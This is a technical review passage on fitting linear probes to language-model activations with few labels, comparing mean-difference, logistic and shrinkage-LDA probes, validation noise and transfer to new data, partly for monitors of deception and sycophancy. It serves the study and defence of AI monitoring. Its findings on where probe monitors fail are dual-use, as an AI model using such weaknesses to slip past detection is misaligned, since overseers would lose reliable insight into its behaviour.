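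With 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset contained, logistic regression with an L2 penalty on all coordinates was most often the best baseline, ahead of PCA with 100 components or fewer and the nonlinear methods. Kantamneni and colleagues report the best method only for this largest size, where dimensionality reduction has the least noise to remove, so their results don't show whether PCA would win with 20 labels.

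They tested whether SAE latents help. Choosing among the five baselines and an SAE probe did no better on average than choosing among the baselines alone, at any training size. The result was the same when they varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 percent, and logistic regression beat an SAE probe on average when they flipped some of the training labels. With the smallest training sets, several methods often had a perfect validation score, and a tie-breaking rule then selected the SAE probe.

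The five baselines do not include the mean difference δ. Kantamneni and colleagues used class means only to decide which SAE latents to keep. But their search over C may have included probes close to δ. For standardized activations with 3,584 coordinates, the penalty at C = 0.00001 is more than 100 times the average curvature of the loss, which makes a logistic probe nearly the same as δ.

Qu compared class means with a tuned logistic probe, using two to ten labels per class. On E5-Mistral, the tuned probe was 4 points more accurate on average. Every class had the same number of examples, so the bias in the midpoint threshold cancels. The number of labels also limited accuracy on this model. With 30 to 50 labels per class, the tuned probe closed more than 80 percent of its gap to an encoder that had done much better with fewer labels. The tasks had 4 to 150 classes and the embeddings were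 trained for comparing texts, so the result may not apply to a two-class probe for deception.

Two other studies suggest that the model's input may matter more than how the probe is fitted. Amini and Ciaramita (2023), in *In-Context Probing*, put an instruction before each text and trained logistic probes on the encoder of FLAN-T5. With 40 labeled examples, these probes were competitive with putting worked examples in the prompt on three sentence-classification tasks. They stopped training early and used 30 percent of the examples for validation, which leaves 28 of the 40 for fitting. Tillman and Mossing found that asking GPT-4o about the category before reading its last activation helped most when positive examples were scarce. For their probes on raw activations, C = 0.001 worked best, a much stronger penalty than the default. Neither study included δ.

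The best of Alpman and Altun's few-label probes needed about 19 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.98 on conversations from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, 21 to reach 0.81 on the true and false answers of TruthfulQA, and 57 to reach 0.77 on mathematics problems from MATH-500. These figures come from the best probe at each number of labels, so they don't show how the fitting methods compare.

### Hundreds of labels

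Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared δ with a logistic probe on 500 concepts, far more than any other study, and tuned each method's settings separately. For each concept, they used 144 training examples, of which 72 were passages GPT-4o mini wrote to express the concept and 72 were ordinary responses that served as negatives. The test passages included harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives average AUROCs on the two Gemma models for both methods and for a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a passage.

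| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The mean difference and the logistic probe showed no statistically significant difference in performance. In the larger model, each method led by about 0.02 at one of the two layers tested, so testing only one layer could have made either method look better.

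The tie is good evidence that δ needs no correction for many concepts, but the concepts tested were easy. A method that only counts words reached 0.914, which left the probes little room to do better. The probes were also trained on every token in each passage, so they had far more than 144 activations to learn from, although tokens from the same passage are not independent examples.

Finding a direction by its variance worked far worse than finding it from class means. Using the top principal component of the positive examples as the probe gave an AUROC of 0.652, and linear artificial tomography, the method based on differences between pairs, reached 0.712. Choosing a single SAE latent with the labeled training examples instead of by its published description raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, probably because 144 examples are enough to rule out most irrelevant latents.

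Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on a set in which only about 1 percent of passages were positive, and the ranking hardly changed. They trained on balanced classes and chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the test data, so this result applies to rare positives at test time, not to training on few positives.

Alpman and Altun's results are less consistent. They trained the full range of shrinkage probes, from near-plain LDA to δ, on four models. The table gives AUROCs at different shrinkage weights α, with each probe tested on the model that supplied its training activations.

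| Task | Training labels | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 300 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| TruthfulQA | 300 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| MATH-500 | 108 | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.787 |

On two of the tasks, using the covariance hurt performance, and the best choice was to ignore it or nearly ignore it. On TruthfulQA, even a weak correction at α = 0.9 added 0.058. The small lead of δ on MATH-500 could easily be chance, since there were only 108 test problems. The probes in each row used the same activations and no threshold, so neither scaling nor calibration can explain the differences.

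The benefit on TruthfulQA plausibly arises because the dataset contains several answers to each question. The subject of the question therefore varies a lot within each class but has nothing to do with truth, and a probe can use a covariance estimate to subtract that variation. Alpman and Altun's logistic probe also did well there, with an AUROC of about 0.94, inferred from their other figures. On a sycophancy task, where the probe had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user, logistic regression scored 0.82 and δ scored 0.78.

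How a study combines tokens can matter as much as the fitting method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains probes on Llama-3.1-8B activations from about 490 examples of honest and deceptive instructions. With only the last token, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.996 and δ had 0.948. When scores were averaged over all the relevant tokens, both reached 1.000.

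Other comparisons at this size also gave conflicting results. Penalized logistic regression did better in von Rütte and colleagues' results, while PLS did better at 200 labels in those of Cho and Lee and their coauthors. None of these results establishes a particular number of labels at which a tuned probe overtakes plain δ.

Alpman and Altun compared δ with cross-validated logistic regression as the training set grew, but they mostly tested the probes on a different model from the one that supplied the training activations. They report one such comparison on the original model, using probes trained on another set of prompts, JBB-Behaviors, and tested on XSTest. More labels lowered the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.98 to 0.96, because cross-validation chose a weaker penalty, while δ did equally well at every training-set size. Since the test prompts came from a different dataset, this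 result may not hold for prompts similar to the training prompts.

They also report that on TruthfulQA, with α fixed at 0.1, a larger training set raised a shrinkage probe's AUROC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89. The higher figure is only slightly above the 0.873 that δ reached with 300 labels, so with this little shrinkage, most of the labels in the larger set compensate for a noisy covariance estimate.

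### Thousands of labels

With more labels, the correction is usually worth making. Lee and colleagues' penalized logistic probe, Sadeghi and Becker's shrinkage probes and Gao and colleagues' tuned probe clearly beat δ.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports one exception, a tie on sycophantic replies. With 2,736 training examples, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.975 and δ had 0.976 at the last token. On high-stakes situations, with 3,000 examples, logistic regression scored 0.993 on the test set, while δ had a cross-validated score of 0.949 at the same layer. The study picked its layers by how well δ did, which slightly favors δ in both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark found another exception, with δ about as accurate as logistic regression in their two larger models.

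The size of the gap depends on how much irrelevant variation the two classes share. In the sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, so a correction has little to subtract. TruthfulQA has much more shared variation. Lee, Sadeghi, Cho and Alpman and their coauthors all use it, so their studies are not fully independent evidence that δ falls short. But Lee and colleagues also found the gap on two other datasets, and Sadeghi and Becker found it on Yelp reviews.

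Bhandari and colleagues used very large training sets, which determined the class means almost exactly, but δ still did worse than plain LDA on all three models. With that many examples, the usual C = 1 applies almost no penalty, but there is also almost no noise for a penalty to control.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the studies by number of labels. A dash means that none of these studies fills that cell. Differences are in AUROC unless marked as accuracy points.

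| Study | Labels | d | Methods | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 1–10 positives | – | δ and tuned logistic probe | – | – |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1–10 positives, up to 1,750 negatives | 3,584 and 8,192 | Logistic, SAE, attention, cosine to class means | C = 1 in main results | Extra negatives add about 0.05; no plain δ |
| – | 10–99, two classes | – | δ and tuned logistic probe | – | – |
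| Qu | 2–10 per class, 4–150 classes | 384 to 4,096 | Class means, logistic, shrinkage LDA | Cross-validation on the few labels | Tuned logistic 4 points ahead of class means on E5-Mistral |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 2–1,024 | 3,584 and 4,096 | Logistic, PCA, three nonlinear methods | Validation AUROC | Logistic most often best at 1,024; no δ |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | 144 | 2,304 and 3,584 | δ, logistic | Each method tuned | Tie |
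| Alpman and Altun | 108–300 | 2,560 to 4,096 | δ, shrinkage LDA | Results for each α | Near tie on two tasks; shrinkage 0.058 ahead on TruthfulQA |
| Cho and colleagues | Up to 400 | 3,584 | Class means after PLS, logistic | C = 0.1 | Near tie up to 100; class means 1.2–1.5 points ahead at 200 and 400 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | 490–3,000 | 4,096 | δ, logistic | Fixed penalty | Between a tie and logistic about 0.05 ahead |
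| Sadeghi and Becker | About 1,000 and 2,900 | 3,840 and 4,096 | δ, shrinkage LDA | Results for each λ | Shrinkage ahead in all six cases |
| Lee and colleagues | 3,300–16,000 | 3,584 and 4,096 | δ, logistic, shrinkage LDA | C = 0.001 | Logistic 0.12 ahead on average |

The two empty rows would take little effort to fill. A researcher could draw hundreds of small training sets from a dataset that already has thousands of labels, fit both probes to each set and test them on the remaining examples. Many draws would be needed because results from a single draw of three or ten positives depend heavily on which examples it contains.

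## Whether a penalty can be chosen with only a handful of labels

The best results for penalized probes come from researchers who had plenty of labels to tune on. Gao and colleagues, for example, used roughly 240 validation statements about cities to compare 100 penalties. Advocates of the mean difference δ object that someone with 10 or 20 labels can't do this and should use them all to estimate δ. Tyagi and Heimersheim took this view in their main experiments and held out no positives for validation.

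Refitting on all the labels after choosing the settings recovers the accuracy lost by holding some out. The harder problem is that settings chosen using only ten labels may be poor. Users of δ face this problem too, because they still have to pick a layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for instance, fixed its logistic penalty in advance but used cross-validation to choose layers.

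### How noisy a validation score is

Five positive and five negative validation examples form 25 pairs, so AUROC moves in steps of 0.04. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula estimates its standard error. If A is the true AUROC,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. For A = 0.80:

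| Validation examples | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 0.15 |
| 5 positive, unlimited negative | 0.12 |
| 25 positive, 25 negative | 0.06 |
| 100 positive, 100 negative | 0.03 |

Extra negatives help only a little, so the number of positives sets the limit when positives are rare. The formula also treats the probe as fixed, but in cross-validation the fitted probes vary with the sample. Formulas of this kind leave that variation out, as O'Connell and Speiser (2026) point out in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*.

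A large validation set can still contain very few examples of one class. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, generated 2,560 validation responses per model and chose each model's probe layer by balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' recall. For Qwen, only two of the responses were unsafe, so half of the selection score depended on those two, which both came from the same family of scenarios.

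### Taking the best of many

A search over 32 layers, ten penalties and five component counts tries 1,600 combinations. Even if none of them detects the concept, some will score well on the validation set by luck. The table gives the average validation AUROC of the best combination when none detects the concept and their errors are independent.

| Candidates tried | 5 + 5 examples | 25 + 25 examples | 100 + 100 examples |
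|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Real candidates are far from independent, because neighboring layers and penalties give similar probes. 1,600 combinations may behave like a few dozen independent ones, but with ten validation examples, a few dozen are still enough to make a useless probe look excellent.

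Ties are also common. If scores are Gaussian, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 ranks all ten examples perfectly about 11 percent of the time. Among ten such probes with independent errors, at least one does so about 69 percent of the time. When penalties tie for the best score, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is used. Gao and colleagues and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) both broke ties in favor of the stronger penalty, a sensible rule when labels are few.

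A penalty can be a good choice even if its validation score is inflated. Suppose a strong penalty gives a true AUROC of 0.85 and a weak one 0.75, and their validation scores have a correlation of 0.5. With five validation examples per class, the weak penalty scores higher about a quarter of the time. Choosing by validation score therefore gives an average true AUROC of about 0.825, which is 0.025 lower than always using the strong penalty. It would take about 30 validation examples per class to choose the weak penalty only 5 percent of the time.

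So the disagreement is partly about how good the default is. Tuning on a few labels can improve on a bad default, as when cross-validation beat C = 1 by three to four points in Qu's experiments. That comparison doesn't show whether cross-validation would have beaten a well-chosen strong penalty.

The validation score used to choose a penalty shouldn't also serve as the estimate of the resulting probe's performance. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this practice and nested cross-validation on simulated datasets whose two classes did not differ. Nested cross-validation repeats the entire search inside each training fold, then scores the selected model on examples the search never used. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that nested cross-validation gave unbiased estimates at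 every sample size tested, while ordinary cross-validation remained substantially biased even with 1,000 examples.

Measurements on language models suggest that the bias is modest when labels are plentiful, but they don't show how large it is with ten labels. Lee and colleagues found that nesting changed their AUROCs by at most 0.010. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on other folds and found that accuracy differed by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

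### Cross-validation with very few labels

K-fold cross-validation splits the labeled examples into K parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others, so every label is used for both training and testing. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found that cross-validation estimated later test performance better than a single held-out set, especially when data were scarce. The paper recommends choosing settings by cross-validation and then retraining on all the data.

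O'Connell and Speiser's theory explains part of K-fold's advantage over random splits. Random splits test some examples more often than others, which adds noise that K-fold avoids by testing every example equally often. Repeating K-fold with new splits reduces the noise from splitting, and *Estimating misclassification error* recommends 10 to 30 repetitions. Repetition does not remove the noise that comes from having only ten labels.

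That remaining noise can be large. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Metric for Linear Classifiers* (2019) tested five-fold cross-validation on ovarian cancer data with 4,000 features, close to the width of a residual stream. With 20 to 100 examples, the cross-validated AUROC estimates were further from the test results than two Bayesian estimators' were. In the simulations of *Validating the Validation* (2019), cross-validated AUROCs were often off by more than 0.05, and their error bars were too narrow because the training sets overlapped.

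When K-fold estimates AUROC by comparing examples within folds, it also leaves out most positive-negative pairs. With five positives and five negatives in five folds, each fold contains one of each, so K-fold uses only five of the 25 possible pairs. Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out each positive with each negative in turn and uses all 25. O'Connell and Speiser show that, under reasonable conditions, leave-pair-out has the smallest variance of the balanced schemes they consider. It takes 25 fits with ten labels and 625 with 50, which is practical for a linear probe.

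Kantamneni and colleagues changed how they selected the penalty as the training set grew. They held out two examples at a time with 4 to 12 labels, used six folds with 13 to 128, and used a single 80/20 split above that. The switch to a single split probably comes too early. At 129 labels the validation set has 26 examples, and for a true AUROC of 0.80 the standard error rises from about 0.04 with six folds to about 0.09. They didn't compare this protocol with a fixed penalty, so their results show that it is workable but don't establish whether it leads to a good penalty.

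Leave-one-out cross-validation can give a badly misleading AUROC, even though it keeps the most training data. It tests one example at a time, so researchers have to pool the scores of different probes to compute an AUROC. Suppose there are five positives and five negatives, and the penalty is very strong. The weights are then close to zero, so each probe's score is almost equal to its constant b. Holding out a positive leaves four positives and five negatives, which puts b at about log(4/5), or −0.22. Holding out a negative gives +0.22. Every held-out positive therefore scores below every held-out negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0, even if the probe's direction is excellent.

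Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) measured the effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. On random data, L2 logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. The bias is worst for strongly regularized models, so tuning by leave-one-out favors penalties that are too weak for a probe with few labels.

Removing one training example of the opposite class for each held-out example corrects the problem by keeping the class balance constant. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. With only two principal components as input, the lower quartile rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

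Ordinary K-fold has a milder version of the problem if the folds can't match the overall class balance. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found pooled AUROCs below 0.3 on random data with ten folds. They recommend computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results. This works because a shift in b doesn't change the order of examples scored by the same probe. Leave-pair-out avoids the problem for the same reason.

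### A fixed or borrowed penalty

A fixed penalty needs no validation labels, and some evidence suggests it can do better than a tuned one. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) simulated 72 kinds of small medical dataset, with 100 to 500 patients and at most 15 predictors. The tuned penalties varied widely and were negatively correlated with the best ones. Penalties set in advance gave more accurate coefficients and predictions than tuned ones.

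In one of their examples, two datasets of 100 patients with a single yes-or-no predictor differed in one patient's outcome. Leave-one-out tuning chose the weakest available penalty, 0.000001, for one dataset and the strongest, 100, for the other. These simulations had far fewer predictors than examples and did not focus on ranking, which is less sensitive to the penalty than predicted probabilities are. They are better evidence for caution about tuning than for any particular penalty value for a probe.

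A probe's penalty can be set from an assumption about how large its scores should be. In Bayesian terms, an L2 penalty with scikit-learn's parameter C is a prior with variance C on each weight. With d standardized coordinates, the score then has a prior standard deviation of about √(Cd). For d = 4,096, the default C = 1 implies typical log-odds of about ±64, which is far too confident. C = 0.001 implies about ±2, or probabilities near 12 and 88 percent. Setting C = 4/d gives ±2 for any d.

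With C fixed, the probe also corrects for more of the correlated noise as the number of labels, n, grows. While scores are small, it corrects mainly along directions with variance above 4/(Cn). At C = 0.001, this threshold is 400 for ten labels, 80 for 50 and 20 for 200. If 4,096 standardized coordinates have variances that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the probe corrects along about one direction with ten labels, five with 50 and 23 with 200. With ten labels, the probe therefore stays close to the mean difference of standardized activations, so a somewhat wrong C does little harm.

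The best experimental support comes from Lee and colleagues, whose sweep on Qwen2.5-7B found C = 0.001 best on all three of their datasets. On instruction-tuned models, changing C from 1 to 0.001 raised the average AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Tillman and Mossing also found 0.001 best on GPT-4o. But Lee and colleagues had thousands of labels, so using this value with 20 labels relies on the argument above.

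A natural extension is to tune the penalty on a related concept with more labels. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does something similar by choosing one layer, one way of combining tokens and one C for each model and using them across six benchmarks, but it doesn't test these choices on a concept left out of the tuning. Tyagi and Heimersheim tuned C on a separate pool of labels for the same concept, which is an easier case.

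The best penalty depends on the number of labels, so a penalty borrowed from a larger dataset should be tuned on training sets as small as the one it will be used on. A researcher with 20 labels for deception and 3,000 for false statements could draw hundreds of training sets of 20 from the larger dataset, test every candidate value of C on the remaining examples, and keep the value with the best average AUROC. This removes nearly all the validation noise, but deception may still need a different penalty.

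A layer chosen on other datasets may be easier to reuse than a penalty. In the base models Lee and colleagues tested, the best layer ranged across datasets from 12 to 14 in Llama and from 14 to 16 in Mistral, and was always 18 in Qwen. All three datasets concerned factual errors or hallucination, so the best layer might differ for a less closely related concept.

### Shrinkage formulas and averages over layers

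The Ledoit–Wolf formula also sets its shrinkage without validation labels, though Qu's results with shrinkage were mixed on tasks with few classes.

Another way to avoid a noisy choice is to average several probes. Lee and colleagues standardized the activations, trained a penalized probe at each layer, and averaged the predicted probabilities of the five layers that did best in cross-validation. These are the mean AUROCs over three models and three datasets:

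| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.918 |
| One at random | 0.918 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Average of all | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen afterward | 0.952 |
| Average of five chosen by cross-validation | 0.954 |

Using the middle layer or averaging all layers requires no labels to choose a layer and scores only about 0.01 lower than the best choices. Searching over layers can therefore gain little, and with only ten labels the search is noisy and could easily make the result worse. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between layers, so it can't correct for a topic that all the positive examples share.

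### Leakage from scaling and PCA

Cross-validation is meant to estimate performance on new examples, so nothing in the fitting process should use the held-out ones. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that selecting features on the full dataset, including the held-out labels, biased results much more than tuning parameters on it.

Scaling and PCA don't use labels, so many researchers apply them to the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, reviewed 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validation and found that seven had done some preprocessing of this kind. They show that this can bias the cross-validation estimate in either direction, because the held-out examples helped determine the transformation and are no longer equivalent to new examples.

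Including test activations when fitting PCA can therefore distort the score, even though it can't leak the test labels. Moscovich and Rosset report that *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation* (Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, 2015) found overly optimistic results when PCA was fitted to all the data from gene-expression studies. The size of this bias is unknown for a probe with 20 labels, but it is easy to prevent by computing the means, standard deviations and components from the training fold and applying them unchanged to the held-out fold. Computing them from a separate pool of unlabeled activations also prevents the bias, and gives much better estimates than eight or 16 training examples.

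### Held-out accuracy below chance

A probe that has learned nothing should be right about half the time on balanced data. An online forum discussion described probes that consistently did worse. The experimenter shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which should destroy its knowledge of facts, and took two datasets of 1,500 statements each about cities. The experimenter then trained probes on 80 percent of each dataset and tested them on the rest. With 2,400 training examples and 5,120 dimensions, the probes could memorize much of their training data.

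The random split was probably the cause. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the split puts two of them in the test set. If both test statements are false, the training set has five true statements about India and three false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth gets both test statements wrong. If both test statements are true, a probe that learns the opposite association also gets both wrong. If one is true and one is false, the training statements are balanced and the probe's expected accuracy is 50 percent. Averaged over all splits, its accuracy on statements about India is 28 percent.

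This is the leave-one-out problem within a topic instead of across the whole dataset. In the forum discussion, the below-chance scores disappeared when the experimenter switched to 10,000 newly generated inputs. When new examples aren't available, a researcher can put all statements about a topic in the same fold, which also better tests whether the probe works on new topics. If the examples come in matched pairs, keeping each pair in the same fold preserves the balance, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did when choosing its layers.

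Consistently low accuracy is therefore a reason to check the split rather than reverse the probe's sign, which would only hide the problem. A single low score on a tiny test set is much weaker evidence of a problem, since random guessing gets three or fewer out of ten right about 17 percent of the time.

### A procedure for 10, 50 and 200 labels

These steps assume balanced classes. With very few positives, the number of positives is a better guide than the total number of labels, so the advice for ten labels applies to a dataset with three positives and 1,750 negatives.

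With 10 labels, it is better to fix every setting in advance than to tune any of them. The layer can be one chosen for a related concept in the same model, or the middle layer. The activations can be standardized using unlabeled examples, and all ten labels can then be used to train a probe with C = 4/d or to compute the mean difference. Leave-pair-out AUROC can reveal a gross failure but shouldn't be used to choose between settings. Experiments with thousands of labels support the choice of layer, and direct experiments support the case against using leave-one-out. The penalty and the advice not to tune rest on argument, because researchers haven't compared a tuned probe with one that uses a strong fixed penalty at this size.

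With 50 labels, a reasonable procedure compares only a few candidates, such as the mean difference, C = 4/d and a penalty ten times weaker. It uses five folds, each with five examples of each class, and keeps related texts in the same fold where possible. It computes AUROC within each fold, averages the results, and repeats this with at least ten different splits. C = 4/d is the default, and another candidate replaces it only if it scores clearly better. If two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 0.04, so a smaller lead is weak evidence that one is better. Experiments and theory support the design of the folds, but the short list and the rule for switching rest on argument alone.

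With 200 labels, it becomes reasonable to search a wide range of C by repeated cross-validation, include PLS with two to five components, and either average the five best layers or keep a borrowed one. The final probe is then refit on all 200 labels with the chosen C, and nested cross-validation gives the score to report. Experiments support each of these methods, but mostly on larger datasets. The standard error of the difference between two candidates is still about 0.02, so a search at this size can rule out a bad penalty but can't reliably pick the best of several good ones.

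## Which directions hold up on new data and in steering

Cross-validation picks the probe that does best on examples like the training set. But monitors are used on other kinds of text too, and researchers reuse probe directions to steer a model's behavior. In both settings, the mean-difference direction δ sometimes beats probes that detect the concept better on data like the training set. The evidence is mixed for new data and more consistent for steering, but nearly all of it comes from training sets of 800 examples or more.

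### How a better detector can lose

Suppose that in a new dataset the class means differ by δ′ and the within-class covariance is Σ′. A probe with weights w separates the new classes by

$$\frac{w^{\top}\delta'}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma'\,w}}$$

standard deviations. LDA maximizes this quantity for the δ and Σ of the training data, which guarantees nothing about δ′ and Σ′.

In the training data of the earlier two-coordinate example, the concept raises coordinate 1 by one unit, text length moves both coordinates, and LDA subtracts 0.95 times coordinate 2 to cancel the effect of length. The table gives each probe's accuracy with a threshold midway between the new class means. The middle probe adds λ = τ to the covariance, where τ is the average variance per coordinate.

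| Data | δ | LDA with λ = τ | Full LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 69% | 81% | 95% |
| All texts equally long | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Same variances, no correlation | 69% | 67% | 64% |
| Concept raises both coordinates | 69% | 68% | 53% |

If all the new texts have the same length, the correction has no length variation to cancel and only adds noise from coordinate 2. If the concept raises both coordinates in the new data, full LDA subtracts almost all of the signal. Regularization reduces both the gain on familiar data and the losses on new data like this.

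A flexible probe can also rely on a cue that exists only in its training set. Suppose the concept shifts one coordinate by 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a punctuation quirk shifts another by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. LDA gives the punctuation coordinate 250 times as much weight as the concept coordinate. It is over 99 percent accurate on the training data but only 54 percent accurate on new data without the quirk. δ gives the punctuation coordinate a tenth of the concept coordinate's weight and is 69 percent accurate on both. LDA with λ = τ also ignores the quirk almost completely, and is 70 percent accurate on the training data and 69 percent on the new data. But δ does not protect against a cue that shifts the activations as much as the concept does.

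### From easy questions to hard ones

The first version of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) provides early evidence for the mean difference δ. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic arithmetic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and tested whether probes could still recover the right answer. In the hardest test, they trained probes on easy questions that the model answered truthfully and tested them on hard questions that it answered untruthfully. δ had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for LDA.

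These probes had 4,096 training examples, so this was not a test with few labels. The logistic penalty was fixed at 0.001, which hardly constrains the probe if that figure is the λ of an averaged loss and the coordinates have roughly unit variance. Unregularized LDA is least stable when the number of training examples is close to the number of coordinates, as it would be here for a model with about 4,096 coordinates. A stronger logistic penalty or some shrinkage in LDA might therefore have closed part of the gap.

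δ did not keep its lead in the revised paper, which covers 12 datasets. There, Mallen and Belrose got their best results from logistic regression on contrast pairs, which give the probe activations for the same question with opposite answers. This recovered 89 percent of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

### The same medical answers in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied only the writing style of 500 medical exam questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them as textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and casual internet writing. They asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and trained probes on the models' activations.

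The training set contained 800 examples from the textbook version of 400 questions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models for activations taken at two positions in the text.

| Style | Logistic, last question token | δ, last question token | Logistic, first answer token | δ, first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
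| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |

At the last question token, the two probes nearly tie when averaged over all styles, 0.721 to 0.724. δ is clearly ahead only on clinical notes, where it scored higher in all four models. The scores for the three new styles include rewritten versions of the training questions. On the 100 questions not used in training, δ's lead on clinical notes grew from 0.058 to 0.070, so some of the logistic probe's performance may have come from training on other versions of the same questions.

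Answer length is a possible confound. Claude tended to make correct answers longer, and a classifier using only word count had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten texts. Mishra and colleagues showed that a logistic probe still works on the original answers, where length is uninformative, but with an AUROC of only 0.653. Part of the difference between δ and logistic regression could therefore come from how each uses length.

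### Did the L2 penalty cause the loss?

Mishra and colleagues attribute the result on clinical notes to the L2 penalty, which they think made the logistic probe overweight textbook prose. This explanation is probably backwards. A stronger penalty moves a logistic probe toward a mean difference, so if δ does better on clinical notes, a strong enough penalty should help. (A moderate penalty could still be worse than either extreme.)

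Their penalty was also probably very weak. They used scikit-learn's default of C = 1, which for standardized activations with 2,304 to 4,096 coordinates is roughly 580 to 1,000 times the value at which the penalty matches the average curvature of the loss. The probes' outputs also suggest a weak penalty, whatever the scale of the activations. For one question, a probe gave the wrong answer a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. The second probability corresponds to log-odds of −5.8, whereas a well-calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would rarely go beyond ±3.

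A penalty that is too weak is therefore a serious alternative explanation. It is consistent with Alpman and Altun's results on transfer from JBB-Behaviors to XSTest, where AUROC was lower with a weaker penalty.

Fitting noise may not be the whole explanation, though. At the first answer token, the logistic probe beat δ by 0.072 on textbook prose. Choosing the layer by the logistic probe's own textbook score would inflate this lead, but probably not by that much. A probe that had only fitted noise would have scored below δ on textbook prose too, so the logistic probe may have learned a correction that works there but fails on shorthand.

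A sweep over C on the same activations would help to decide. It should leave the activations unstandardized, so that the strong-penalty end is δ itself, and continue until the probe's direction matches δ. The explanations predict different results:

- If the penalty caused the loss, AUROC on clinical notes will rise as the penalty gets weaker.
- If the penalty was too weak, strengthening it will raise AUROC on both clinical notes and textbook prose.
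- If the correction fits only textbook prose, strengthening the penalty will raise AUROC on clinical notes and lower it on textbook prose.

Repeating the sweep with 100, 200 and 400 training questions would show how much of the loss is noise, because more labels reduce noise but don't fix a correction that doesn't fit clinical notes. The experiment would take little work or compute, since Mishra and colleagues have released their code and texts, and training and evaluating their full set of probes took one or two hours on a CPU.

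Changing the training data helped about as much as changing the method. Spreading the 400 training questions evenly over the four styles raised the logistic probe's AUROC on clinical notes by an average of 0.079 and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.033. A researcher who can label some examples in the new style may therefore do better to add them than to switch to δ.

### From one trivia dataset to another

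Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA without retraining. Each probe used the layer that did best on TriviaQA. A dash in this table of AUROCs means the score was not significantly above chance.

| Model | Test data | δ | Logistic | LDA | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | HaluEval | 0.616 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.745 |
| Gemma | PopQA | – | – | 0.558 | 0.653 |
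| Llama | HaluEval | 0.597 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Llama | PopQA | 0.589 | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| Qwen | HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.678 |
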